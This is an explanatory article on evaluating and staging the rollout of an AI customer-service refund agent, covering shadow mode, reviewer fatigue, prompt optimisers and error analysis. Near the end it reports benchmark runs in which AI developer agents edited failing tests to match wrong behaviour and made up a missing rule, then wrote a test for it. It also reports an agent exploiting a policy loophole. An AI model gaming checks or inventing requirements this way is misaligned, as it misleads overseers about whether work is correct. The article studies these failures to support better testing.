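Some failures should stop the agent after a single confirmed case, however well it does otherwise. At the refund desk, these are refunds to someone who doesn't own the order, changes to an account without an identity check, and refunds above £100 without a supervisor's approval. If cost were the only test, an agent that makes 38 ordinary mistakes a month could also pay a stranger £5,000 about ten times a year before the retailer lost money, and few managers would agree to that.

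Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends that companies set thresholds for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety before an agent leaves the test environment. The thresholds should be stricter for a chatbot that handles money than for an internal research assistant. The response cites IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard that ties the permitted probability of a failure to its consequences.

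Ordinary software should enforce as many of these limits as it can. The payment system can reject unapproved refunds above £100, restrict refunds to the original payment method, and cap the agent's daily total. If refunds normally come to about £2,600 a day, a cap of £4,000 would limit the losses from a repeated fault.

The £100 limit would reduce the cost of the two worst mistakes in the example to about £100 each, and the monthly total from £11,520 to £1,720. That is less than the staff's mistakes cost, even though the agent would be no more accurate.

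### Five stages for the refund desk

The retailer can hand over the work in stages and go back a stage if something goes wrong. At every stage, staff handle the 80 rare or expensive requests that come in each month, because the agent failed 30% of its runs on those. The thresholds below are invented, and another company would need its own.

| Stage | Enter when | Stop or go back when |
|---|---|---|
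| Offline test on the 200 hidden cases and the attack cases | The test has passed its audit | The agent breaches a limit in any run |
| Shadow mode on live requests for a month | The offline test shows no breach, and the worst plausible result is under 145 mistakes a month | The agent proposes a breach, or live data differ from the test copy |
| Staff approve each ordinary refund | In shadow mode, the agent made no more mistakes than staff on ordinary requests | Reviewers miss more than six of 20 planted mistakes |
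| The agent acts alone on a random tenth of ordinary requests | A month has passed without a breach, and staff have practised switching the agent off | One breach, or clearly more complaints than staff receive |
| The agent handles most ordinary requests, with 100 random audits a week | Two months have passed without a breach, and customers write back no more often than they do to staff | One breach, or six mistakes in a week's audits |

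Offline tests come first because they cost little to run and can't hurt a customer. They are also the only safe way to stage an attack hundreds of times. But they use past cases, and the agent works in a copy of the retailer's systems.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent works on live requests but its output has no effect. The harness lets it read real orders, then records the refund it would have issued. Staff handle the same requests as usual, without seeing the agent's output.

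This tests the agent on current requests and real data, with a much larger sample. If the agent gets 62 of a month's 2,000 requests wrong, the plausible range narrows from 25–99 mistakes a month to roughly 47–77.

Staff decisions are an imperfect standard for judging those requests. Suppose staff get 60 wrong and the agent gets 62 wrong, mostly on different requests. The two will disagree about 120 times. A manager who assumes staff are always right will conclude that the agent fails 6% of the time, about twice its true rate. In the home-care study described earlier, the scheduler sided with the new model in most disagreements.

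An experienced colleague should therefore judge every disagreement blind, as in the offline test. Staff and the agent may also misread the policy in the same way, so the colleague should check perhaps 200 of the requests on which they agreed. At three minutes each, these reviews take about 16 hours in total.

Shadow mode can't test a whole conversation, because the customer replies to the staff's message and never sees the agent's. It also can't show what the agent does when a payment fails halfway through.

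### Why human approval weakens

In the approval stage, the agent's messages and refunds reach customers for the first time, but only after a staff member approves them. This protects customers only to the extent that staff read the drafts carefully.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers' latest reviews had 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code than their earliest ones. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a backlog was growing.

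The agents improved during 2025 and the researchers didn't measure code quality directly, so reviewers may have been right to relax. However, better agents alone can hardly explain why approval followed a reviewer's own experience more closely than the date. Reviewers also hadn't become more lenient with everyone, because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The drop in comments is weaker evidence, since better code gives a reviewer less to comment on.

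Approval requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. The refund desk's approval screen should show the order, the delivery date, any earlier refunds and the amount to be refunded. If it shows only the agent's summary, a reviewer can't notice that the agent looked up the wrong kettle.

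Even attentive reviewers disagree about how risky an agent's action is. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people who labelled the risk of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52).

More experience with an agent doesn't always mean less oversight. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, 9% of the time compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have replaced some approvals with watching. The software developer Simon Willison argued in August 2026 that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't produce safe behaviour. Watching works for a long coding session, but not for a refund, which is complete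 before anyone can interrupt it.

The retailer can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by planting some. Each month, it mixes 20 wrong drafts in with the real ones, and the payment system blocks any planted draft that a reviewer approves. Suppose the agent makes 38 real mistakes on ordinary requests. If reviewers catch 70% of them, about 11 reach customers, and if they catch 30%, about 27 do. The approval rate would be almost the same in both cases.

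Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers, rechecking long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their own approval rates next to the defects found later. Even so, the retailer should treat having a person approve every refund as a temporary stage, because someone who checks 100 refunds a week closely may well find more defects than someone who clicks through all 480.

### Acting alone

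When the agent starts to act alone, it handles only a random tenth of ordinary requests, or about 190 a month. At a 2% error rate, it would make about four mistakes a month, too few to measure its accuracy. The retailer uses this stage to find out what happens after the agent acts, such as whether customers write back confused or the accounts department can't match a refund to an order. Because the requests are assigned at random, the retailer can fairly compare the agent's complaints and repeat contacts with those for staff. If the agent got only the easiest requests, it would look better than the staff even if it did the work no better.

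Once the agent handles most ordinary requests, an employee audits 100 of them at random each week, which takes about five hours. An agent with a 2% error rate averages two mistakes per 100, so the retailer stops the agent if an audit finds six or more. An agent still at 2% would reach six by chance about once every 15 months. If the error rate suddenly rose to 8%, the audit would have an 82% chance of detecting it in the first week. The chance of detecting a rise to 4% is only 21% each week, so the retailer should also add up the results each month.

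Complaints can't replace these audits. Anthropic notes that user feedback is sparse and skewed towards severe problems. Feedback at a refund desk is also one-sided, because a customer who receives a £38 refund twice has little reason to report it.

The retailer has to be able to stop the agent quickly, so one switch should send all new requests to staff. If the retailer holds the agent's refunds overnight before paying them, it can also cancel a faulty batch. Someone then checks every refund since the last clean audit, and engineers restore the previous version of the agent. Researchers at Princeton University consider such undo mechanisms especially important when nobody reviews an agent's work before it takes effect.

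All of this depends on staff remembering how to process a refund. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who oversee agents may gradually lose the skills they need to judge the output. The retailer's staff can keep in practice by handling a random 5% of ordinary requests, about 96 a month, on top of the 80 rare or expensive ones. That also keeps the human baseline up to date. The retailer still needs enough trained people to take back about 100 hours of work a month if the agent is switched off.

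### What to retest after a change

A changed agent needs new evidence, and so does an unchanged agent whose work has changed.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model | All offline tests, the measurement of the LLM judge, any confidence threshold, and a short period in shadow mode |
| New instructions or tools | Every case the agent used to pass, every limit and attack case, and new cases for whatever was added |
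| New refund policy | The answer keys first, then the same tests as for new instructions |
| New products, customers or types of fraud | New cases drawn from recent requests |

A new instruction can change how the model handles cases the instruction doesn't concern, because the model processes all its instructions together. For example, a sentence about gift cards can change how it handles kettles. Rerunning only the cases that the new instruction concerns can miss these changes.

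A new model needs the most testing, even if its published scores are higher. Researchers at Princeton University also recommend regular re-evaluation, because suppliers often update their models. Anthropic says that when a better model comes out, teams with good evaluations can upgrade in days, while others face weeks of testing.

### What happened at three companies

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case. In February 2024, a month after launching its AI assistant, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant was handling two-thirds of customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time staff. It also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff and made 25% fewer repeat enquiries. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit. According to The Information, Klarna later reported savings of $39 million in its stock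 market filing.

In May 2025, Klarna turned back to human staff and said that customers should always be able to reach a person. CX Dive (2025) quotes Forrester analyst Kate Leggett, who said that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle more complicated questions. Klarna had also laid off experienced staff. An average satisfaction score can hide poor answers to difficult questions, because simple questions greatly outnumber them.

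Klarna kept using the assistant, though. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million. Quarterly spending on customer service and operations had risen from $42 million to $50 million in a year, but active users had grown by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. Klarna has been more cautious with its latest product, an assistant for shopping, bookings and returns. It released the product to a small group of users first, in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant*.

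The Commonwealth Bank of Australia moved faster, introducing a voice bot in June 2025 and announcing in July that it would cut 45 customer service jobs. The bot asks callers what they need and passes them to a specialist (iTnews, *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*). The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The Finance Sector Union, which represents the staff, disagreed. Its article *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* said calls were rising, managers were offering overtime and team leaders were answering phones.

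The bank reversed the cuts in August and apologised. Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* quotes the bank as saying that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". Nothing in these reports shows that the bot made mistakes. It may even have saved 2,000 calls a week while other causes pushed the total up. The bank needed to know how many people it still required, and testing the bot wouldn't have shown that. To find out, it had to keep the staff for longer and watch their workload.

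L'Oréal saved a lot of time without removing people from the work. Its customer service advisers used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes to issue a discount code, and now they type a prompt. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that case handling time fell by 64%. The figure doesn't measure accuracy, but the advisers are still there to notice a wrong code.

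### Do companies trust their own tests?

Surveys suggest that many companies are willing to rely on automated tests, though how many is unclear. The technology news site VentureBeat asks its readers whether they let agents change live systems based on automated evaluation alone. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents said they already allowed some such changes or were working towards allowing them within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the figure was 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

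The drop may be due as much to who answered as to what companies think. Each survey drew on a separate, self-selected group, and August's had only 140 people. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 53% of the August group, compared with 44% in July. That difference alone doesn't explain the drop, because the share also fell among decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. But an earlier round, reported by Machine Learning Times, put the figure at about two-thirds, so it has moved in both directions.

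The wording of the question also matters. *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* (Millares, 2026) reports on a survey by Caylent, a cloud services company, in which 98% of business leaders said they would let agents change live systems given the right safeguards. That question is hard to say no to because it assumes the right safeguards are in place.

In VentureBeat's survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before release said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed those tests in the past year and then failed with customers. This shows that passing an internal test is often not enough, but the 61% isn't a failure rate, since a company with one failure among 100 releases also counts.

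### Release early or prove it first?

Those failures can support either early release or more testing. If tests miss problems anyway, a company might do better to release the agent early and watch it closely. Anthropic compares its methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one layer may cover the holes in another, and live monitoring catches problems that no test author imagined. While testing continues, staff keep making their 60 mistakes a month, and the refund desk would need 15 months to prove a failure rate below 0.01%.

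Researchers at Princeton University, by contrast, want agents to meet something like the reliability targets that aircraft systems must meet before they enter service, which depend on how bad a failure would be. Monitoring can only detect a failure after it has happened, which is too late if an agent has deleted a database. In March 2026, the researchers said that no agent came close to the reliability of 99.9% or more that they expect high-stakes work to require.

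A retailer whose refund staff are right 97% of the time doesn't need an agent to match that rate when refunding a £38 kettle. A mistake would lose little money, and the retailer could usually correct it. The retailer can therefore accept some uncertainty, start by giving the agent a tenth of ordinary requests and learn from the results.

Account changes are different, because attackers like those who hijacked the Instagram accounts can do a lot of damage before the next audit. The retailer should demand proof before it gives an agent the tool to change email addresses.

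## Why is an evaluation harder to build than a prompt?

So far, the invented retailer has spent most of its effort on measuring the agent and very little on instructing it. In prompt engineering, an engineer writes instructions for the model (the prompt), looks at the output and revises the prompt until the output looks right. This is usually quick. Suppose the agent keeps asking customers for a photo of the broken item, which the retailer's policy doesn't require. In ten minutes, an engineer can add a sentence to the prompt, run the same request again and see the agent pay without asking for a photo.

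It takes much longer to find out whether that sentence made the agent worse at anything else. The agent may now also skip questions it should ask, such as which of two orders the customer means. To check, the retailer needs its 200 cases, the test copy of its systems and the graders. If each case takes half an hour to reconstruct, all 200 take 100 hours. Having two people each grade the staff's 200 past decisions takes another 20 hours, at three minutes per decision. Hand-grading 200 runs to check an LLM judge takes 10 hours, and the audit takes 12.

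| | Prompt | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | A model and an example request | Agreed criteria, representative cases, a test environment, checked graders and some statistics |
| Who has to contribute | One engineer | Engineers, experienced staff and the policy's owner |
| How to tell whether it works | Read the next reply | Compare its verdicts with those of people who know the work |
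| What a mistake looks like | A wrong or odd reply | A believable percentage |

A mistake in an evaluation can also spread to the prompt. Suppose the person who writes the answer keys counts the 30 days from the order date, while staff count from delivery. An agent that counts the way staff do will fail some cases. An engineer who trusts the score will tell the agent to count from the order date. The score goes up, and some customers who are owed a refund stop getting one.

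### Letting software write the prompt

Once a score exists, software can search for a better prompt. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used method. The user supplies a starting prompt, a set of cases, a way to score the results and a limit on the number of runs. GEPA runs the system on a few cases. A language model then uses the transcripts, scores and any written feedback to identify what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on those few cases, GEPA tests it on a larger set.

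GEPA keeps prompts that do best on particular cases, not just the one with the best average. It picks one of these at random to build on, favouring those that lead on the most cases. A prompt that handles gift cards unusually well can therefore be kept even if it is mediocre elsewhere. When the runs are used up, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average.

On six tasks, including maths and questions that need several searches, GEPA scored 6% higher on average than reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself instead of its instructions. It also needed up to 35 times fewer runs.

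Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity is Enough*, found that a simpler optimiser can do about as well. Their ReAPO is a single agent that reads the worst results, revises one prompt over about five rounds and returns the best version. Across six public tests, it cost $17.40 to run, compared with $64.50 for GEPA, and the two usually produced similar scores. The researchers work for UiPath, which sells agent products, and they also tried both optimisers on business tasks. These are the scores on four of them:

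| Task | Original prompt | GEPA | ReAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up insurance claims | 57.3% | 90.3% | 80.2% |
| Scheduling meetings | 44.0% | 70.0% | 85.9% |
| Answering product questions | 83.7% | 73.3% | 92.6% |
| Sorting customer support requests | 75.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% |

Automatic prompt optimisation doubled the score on meetings, but GEPA made the answers to product questions worse, and neither optimiser improved on the original prompt for customer support.

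The optimiser also needs to see transcripts, not only a score. In a further test with a smaller model doing the work, Dumitrescu and colleagues gave ReAPO only the overall score after each round. Its prompt for scheduling meetings scored 36.1%, compared with 51.4% for the original prompt and 71.1% for the prompt ReAPO produced with the transcripts. Hiding the transcripts made little difference for database queries, perhaps because the optimiser already had a lot of information about such a common task.

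None of this helps if the score is wrong. In Agrawal and colleagues' mathematical definition of the problem, the user provides the score, and GEPA can't independently check whether it measures the right thing. If the answer keys wrongly count from the order date, the optimiser will train the agent to do the same, probably sooner than an engineer would.

Even with a sound score, picking the best of many prompts exaggerates the result. Suppose an optimiser tries 20 equally good prompts, each with a 90% chance of success on every case, and tests each on 100 cases. The best of the 20 will score about 95% on average, by luck. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests models on improving agents, found that in 115 of 162 optimisation runs, the final version scored lower on new cases than the best score during the search. Differences between the two sets of cases may explain some of that. Either way,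 the retailer has to keep its 200 hidden cases away from the optimiser as well as the engineers.

An optimiser can also learn habits that raise the score but that customers wouldn't want. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the improved prompt instructed a research agent to put its answer first. This usually helped, but sometimes the agent committed to a wrong answer where it had previously hedged. A refund agent could similarly learn to decide cases it should pass to a supervisor, unless the score penalises such decisions heavily enough.

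The same software can improve an LLM judge, provided people have already supplied the right verdicts. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) did this at Nubank, as described in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*. For each judge, three analysts labelled between 90 and 888 examples from customer conversations and explained their verdicts in writing. GEPA then rewrote the judge's prompt so that its verdicts would match those of the majority of analysts.

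One judge with a hand-written prompt was right 68.9% of the time, which was worse than the 77.8% it would have scored by always giving the more common verdict. GEPA, a prompt optimiser, raised its accuracy to 88.9%. But with 90 labelled examples, about 27 were left for the final test, so the improved judge got only three more right than it would have by always giving the more common verdict. The evidence is stronger for a judge with 816 examples, whose accuracy rose from 58.1% to 73.0%, but it was still wrong more than a quarter of the time. The optimiser saved the team from rewriting prompts by hand, but the analysts still had to decide what was right.

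### People change their standards as they grade

Those decisions are harder because people often don't know their criteria before they start, as *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found. The researchers asked nine practitioners to build graders for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. The practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes graders, and marked outputs as good or bad.

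Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two people first required every name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require it only of most names. One of them also marked some outputs as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," another participant said. The researchers call these changes "criteria drift", which happens because people work out the criteria they need for grading while they grade.

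Even a criterion that sounds exact can mean different things to different people. The participants all wanted no hashtags in the output, but for "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave the name out altogether, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen wrote the same code for both, which matched what only one of them wanted.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time, because participants adapted them to whatever the model produced. Their study can't establish this, since its nine participants spent only about an hour on someone else's task, but later work supports the basic finding that criteria change as people review outputs. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a team whose experts made their criteria more descriptive as they reviewed them. Reviewing chatbot outputs alongside an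 LLM judge's scores then revealed disagreements between the experts and the judge. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) criticises tools that ask for criteria at the start and presents one that derives them from examples.

*PromptOps* (2026) adds that an LLM judge can become less accurate even when the judge itself hasn't changed, which the paper calls "judge drift". If customers start asking about different things or the company changes its policy, a judge that used to agree with people may stop doing so. The retailer therefore has to keep comparing the judge's verdicts with new human ones.

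At the refund desk, some criteria leave little room for drift, such as whether £38 is the right amount. Criteria for the replies can drift more easily. Suppose the manager at first requires only that refusals be polite. After reading 30 of them, she notices that many polite refusals don't give a reason, so she adds that requirement, which improves the evaluation. But suppose she also notices that the agent rarely tells customers when their money will arrive, and decides that they don't need to know. She may be right, or she may have lowered the standard to suit the agent.

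This is awkward for a company that wants to set its standards before it sees the results. I think the retailer should let the criteria change while it works on the small development set, and have the manager record each change and the reason for it. It should then freeze the criteria before anyone runs the agent on the hidden cases. If a hidden case later exposes a real gap in the criteria, the graders have to apply the new criterion to every result, including the staff's.

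### How much time it takes, and what teams do

Husain and Shankar estimate that they spent 60–80% of development time in their own projects on error analysis and evaluation. Error analysis means reading transcripts and sorting the failures into types. Most of that time went into understanding failures rather than building automated checks. Both are experienced practitioners, but they also sell a course on evaluation, and their estimate isn't a measurement across many teams. A company whose agent has a narrower job might spend less time.

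Many teams run agents without a formal test set. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in real or pilot use. Fifteen had no set of test cases with expected results and relied instead on live experiments, user feedback and monitoring. The other five had built their own sets, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

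The researchers also surveyed people who build agents. Among those with agents in use, 74% relied on people to check results, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules. Only 31 people answered that question, so the percentages are rough. Prompts were mostly handmade too, with 34% of respondents writing them entirely by hand, 45% getting help from a language model and 9% using an optimiser.

The interviews help explain why test sets are rare. Teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling data. One company gave each client different tools and dialogue, so it couldn't reuse the same test across clients. An insurance team only learned whether its agent had been right when money was lost or a patient's approval was delayed.

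van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products with language models. Twelve started with "vibe checks", which means trying the product and judging the output by feel. Seventeen collected feedback from users, and only three used LLM judges. Some informal checks were quite organised. The designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same prompt for different characters, read the results aloud and gave each one a mark out of ten in a large spreadsheet.

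Most of the teams that had tried to make their methods more systematic hadn't got as far as they wanted. Some also had results they couldn't use, because they didn't know whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model. Similarly, one interviewee who works on legal research pointed out that a thumbs-down from a user doesn't show which of several possible mistakes the user noticed.

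The data in both studies are from 2025, and practice may have changed since. The studies also describe what teams do, not necessarily what works. Pan and colleagues' sample includes only agents that had reached users, so it can't show how many projects failed because nobody had tested them properly.

### The case for daily use and intuition

Anthropic recommends evaluations but accepts that teams can get "surprisingly far" by testing by hand, using their own product and trusting their intuition. The team behind its coding agent, Claude Code, began by making quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. It added evaluations later, first for narrow qualities such as concise answers and then for more complex behaviors such as over-engineering.

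This approach suits a coding agent well. Programmers who use it all day see many real results and are qualified to judge them. Live experiments then show how a change affects other users, so nobody has to guess which cases will matter. Van der Maden and colleagues go further and argue that informal checks are a necessary response to unpredictable models, and that researchers should help teams organise these checks rather than try to replace them.

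Evaluations can also direct a team's attention to the wrong thing. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result. The test marked this as a failure. An airline might well consider it one too, but a team that looked only at the score would never have discussed whether it was.

Husain and Shankar generally advise against writing evaluators before building a feature, because nobody can predict all the ways a language model will fail. They prefer to write them for errors that people have found. They also warn against aiming for a high pass rate, since an agent may pass every test because the tests are easy.

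These are good arguments for a product whose makers use it and whose users can correct its mistakes, but they are weaker for the refund desk. The retailer's engineers don't normally ask for refunds, so they would have to make up requests. Suppose an engineer tries 30. An agent that is right 97% of the time will make about one mistake, and an agent that is right 93% of the time will make about two. The retailer breaks even at around 93%, but that difference is too small for the engineer to tell which agent is worth using.

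Intuition also becomes less useful as a product grows. Anthropic says the trouble often starts when users complain that an agent feels worse after a change, and the team can't tell whether the users are right. The team then fixes the reported problem and hopes nothing else has broken.

Formal tests and live experiments can also work together, as they did for Nubank's card delivery agent. Gupta and colleagues sent 1% of live traffic to each version that passed offline screening before rolling it out more widely. The best versions raised a customer satisfaction score by 37 percentage points over the first. The later versions also had better tools, so the improvement wasn't due to the tests alone, but the tests did help the team find it.

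Supporters and critics of formal evaluations both start by reading real output and treat human judgment as the standard. They disagree mainly about when to turn their observations into written criteria and repeatable tests. Anthropic sees a benefit in doing this early, because two engineers can read the same specification and expect different behaviour in unusual cases. For the refund desk, the retailer already knows the 30-day and £100 limits, so it can write those test cases before the agent exists. It can work out what makes a good reply once it has some replies to read. It has to finish both before the handover, because after that no employee will check each refund.

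### Does AI remove the difficulty?

Language models can already do much of the work of building an evaluation. In 2024, EvalGen could suggest criteria and write graders, and its suggestions pleasantly surprised eight of its nine users. In a separate test on product descriptions, Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with a fully automatic tool. When a person chose the criteria, four EvalGen checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions. The automatic tool needed nine checks to catch 49%, and some of those checks tested for things nobody cared about. Both sets wrongly rejected 39% of the good descriptions. Today's models would write better checks, but they would still need information about what the company wants.

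*τ^τ-Bench* (pronounced "hyper-tau-bench"; Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well AI agents do that by having them build customer service agents for simulated businesses. Each developer agent received the business's records, such as handbooks, emails, spreadsheets and recorded calls. In some tasks it could also question a simulated client who knew things the records left out. The finished customer service agent then had to handle conversations its developer had never seen.

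The best developer agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, built agents that passed 23.9% of these hidden tests. Agents built by an expert working with a model passed 82.2%. Sierra's own summary, *Hyper-𝜏-bench*, describes the expert as an engineer with deep context. The paper adds that the expert was one of the test's authors and worked from the correct answers that the developer agents had to discover, so most engineers would presumably score lower.

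The average also hides large differences between businesses. Banking accounts for 35 of the 53 tasks, and Opus 5's agents passed only 5.9% of the tests there. They passed 72.8% in retail, not far below the expert's 84.0%. The retail business has 119 separate rules and facts to discover, while the bank has 2,969. A refund desk is much more like the retail business than the bank, so a retailer could expect today's tools to produce a useful first draft of an agent. Models newer than Opus 5 may already do better.

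Hyper-tau-bench measures how well AI builds agents, not evaluations, but the AI developers had to write their own tests because they couldn't see the real ones. In six runs, all using the same coding tool, the developer changed a failing test to match the agent's wrong behaviour instead of fixing the agent. In another run, the developer couldn't find a document mentioned in the records, so it made up the missing rule, wrote a test for it and adjusted the agent until it passed.

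The developers also asked few questions. Where 20 to 25 requirements were known only to the client, no developer asked more than four questions on average. Agents whose developers asked nothing averaged 16%, while those whose developers asked four or more averaged 50%. One developer searched three times for a missing figure, decided it wasn't available and finished the agent without asking the client, who knew it. At the refund desk, the written policy leaves out that the £100 limit applies to the whole request, so a developer that reads only the policy will probably get the limit wrong in both the agent and the tests, which the agent will then pass.

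I would let a coding agent write the payment script, build most of the test copy and draft cases from past requests. Experienced staff should still answer its questions, tell it what it needs to know but hasn't asked, and decide what counts as a correct refund. The retailer should also make the cases and graders read-only for any software used to improve the agent's score.

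## How can engineers without specialist training learn to evaluate?

A retailer that wants to test a refund agent probably employs engineers who can build a test copy of its systems and staff who can recognise a correct refund, but it may have nobody who has studied statistics or machine learning. The engineers can still learn to do most of the evaluation, because much of it resembles ordinary software testing and the rest starts with reading records of what their agent did.

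### What carries over from software testing

Software engineers already write automated tests, read logs to find out why a program failed, and rerun old tests after each change to catch regressions (new faults in something that used to work). These skills carry over directly to evaluating agents. A case with a code grader is an automated test, and a transcript is a detailed log.

Other parts of evaluation are less familiar. An agent can pass a test and later fail it even though nobody has changed anything. Code can't easily decide whether a refusal is clear, so somebody has to judge this consistently. Engineers also tend to write tests for every odd condition they can think of, without asking how common each one is. That works for finding bugs, but a success rate means little unless the test cases resemble real requests and the rate comes with a margin of error.

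In *Testing the Untestable?*, Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues (2025) studied how 21 student teams without specialist training tested applications they had built around a language model. Their third-year university course taught standard software testing and included one lecture on prompts, but didn't formally teach students how to test prompts. In 99 individual reports, students most often described exploring the model's behaviour by hand. Unplanned checks came second, and fewer students used test cases written in advance. One team changed its query "many times until we received consistent and correct results", which doesn't show whether the final version worked on other inputs.

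The students' training helped with the code around the model, such as the parts that read and stored its answers. But some students had trouble deciding whether an answer was wrong or merely unexpected. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much better they would have done with lessons in evaluation.

### Error analysis, step by step

The best place to start is error analysis. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, describe a procedure adapted from qualitative research:

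1. Collect about 100 transcripts that cover different kinds of request.
2. Read each one and write a short note about the first thing that went wrong.
3. Put similar notes into groups and name each group.
4. Count the transcripts in each group.
5. Keep reading until new transcripts stop adding groups or changing the existing ones.

The team waits until then to decide which failures need a grader. Noting just the first failure saves time, because an early mistake often causes the later ones. The reader should describe the problem and leave its cause for later. The current version of their FAQ, *AI Evals*, also recommends recording problems that aren't the model's fault, such as a missing tracking link.

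AI Analyst Lab's *Failure discovery*, part of a course on evaluation for product teams, advises against starting with a detailed checklist, because reviewers who focus on the listed items may miss everything else. In one of its exercises, a checklist with "hallucination" and "SQL error" on it would have caught only one of four failures.

Here are summaries of ten invented transcripts from an early version of the refund agent.

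| | What happened | First problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer with two kettle orders gives no order number. The agent opens the older order and refuses because it is too old. | Chose an order without asking |
| 2 | A £24 mug arrived cracked. The agent pays £24 and confirms it. | None |
| 3 | Two £60 pans from one order arrived broken. The agent pays £60 twice. | Split a £120 request into two |
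| 4 | A blender arrived broken 41 days ago. The agent correctly refuses but doesn't explain why. | Gave no reason |
| 5 | A customer bought two toasters at different prices. The agent pays £35 instead of £42. | Chose an order without asking |
| 6 | An £18 bowl arrived chipped. The agent pays £18 and confirms it. | None |
| 7 | The order system returns an empty page. The agent tells the customer that her order doesn't exist. | Order system returned nothing |
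| 8 | A teapot arrived cracked 52 days ago. The agent correctly refuses, and the customer writes back twice to ask why. | Gave no reason |
| 9 | A customer bought the same scales twice. The agent opens the order it has already refunded and says she has had her money. | Chose an order without asking |
| 10 | A £240 mixer arrived broken. The agent passes the request to a supervisor and tells the customer. | None |

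Transcripts 1, 5 and 9 end in a wrong refusal, a wrong amount and a false statement about an earlier refund. They belong in one group when sorted by the first failure in each transcript, and one change may fix all three. A reader who noted only the endings would record three unrelated problems.

| Group | Count | Harm | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose an order without asking | 3 | Customers don't get the money they are owed | Tell the agent to ask when several orders match |
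| Gave no reason for a refusal | 2 | Customers write back | Tell the agent to name the rule |
| Split a request above the supervisor limit | 1 | The agent breaks a limit | Make the payment system add up refunds on the same order |
| Order system returned nothing | 1 | The customer gets false information | Repair the order system |
| No problem | 3 | None | Nothing |

Voss (2026), in *Ship Real Agents*, recommends ranking failures by severity multiplied by frequency. I would make an exception for the split payment and fix it first, ahead of the largest group of failures. It happened only once, but the retailer has decided that a good average can't make up for breaking the supervisor limit. I would then fix the orders chosen without asking.

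Husain and Shankar suggest building automated graders mainly for failures that persist after the obvious repairs, but the retailer should keep a test for the supervisor limit even after the repair. Code can also check whether the agent paid before the customer said which order she meant. Checking the reasons for refusals would probably take an LLM judge. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples for each failure a judge has to detect, so the engineers should first find out whether one more sentence in the instructions solves the problem.

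These counts aren't failure rates, because the reader picked the ten transcripts for variety.

Error analysis also gets slower as the agent improves. If the agent is right 97% of the time, 100 random transcripts contain only about three failures. The engineer then has to seek out transcripts that are likely to contain failures, such as long conversations or those with repeated tool calls or complaints. *AI Evals* recommends keeping some random transcripts in every batch, because a search for known warning signs can miss new kinds of failure.

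### Why a person should read first

Husain and Shankar want a person to annotate at least 30 of the 100 transcripts before seeing any suggestions from an AI agent, even though a language model could read them all in minutes. Early suggestions can bias the annotator, who may then miss failures that only someone familiar with the product would notice.

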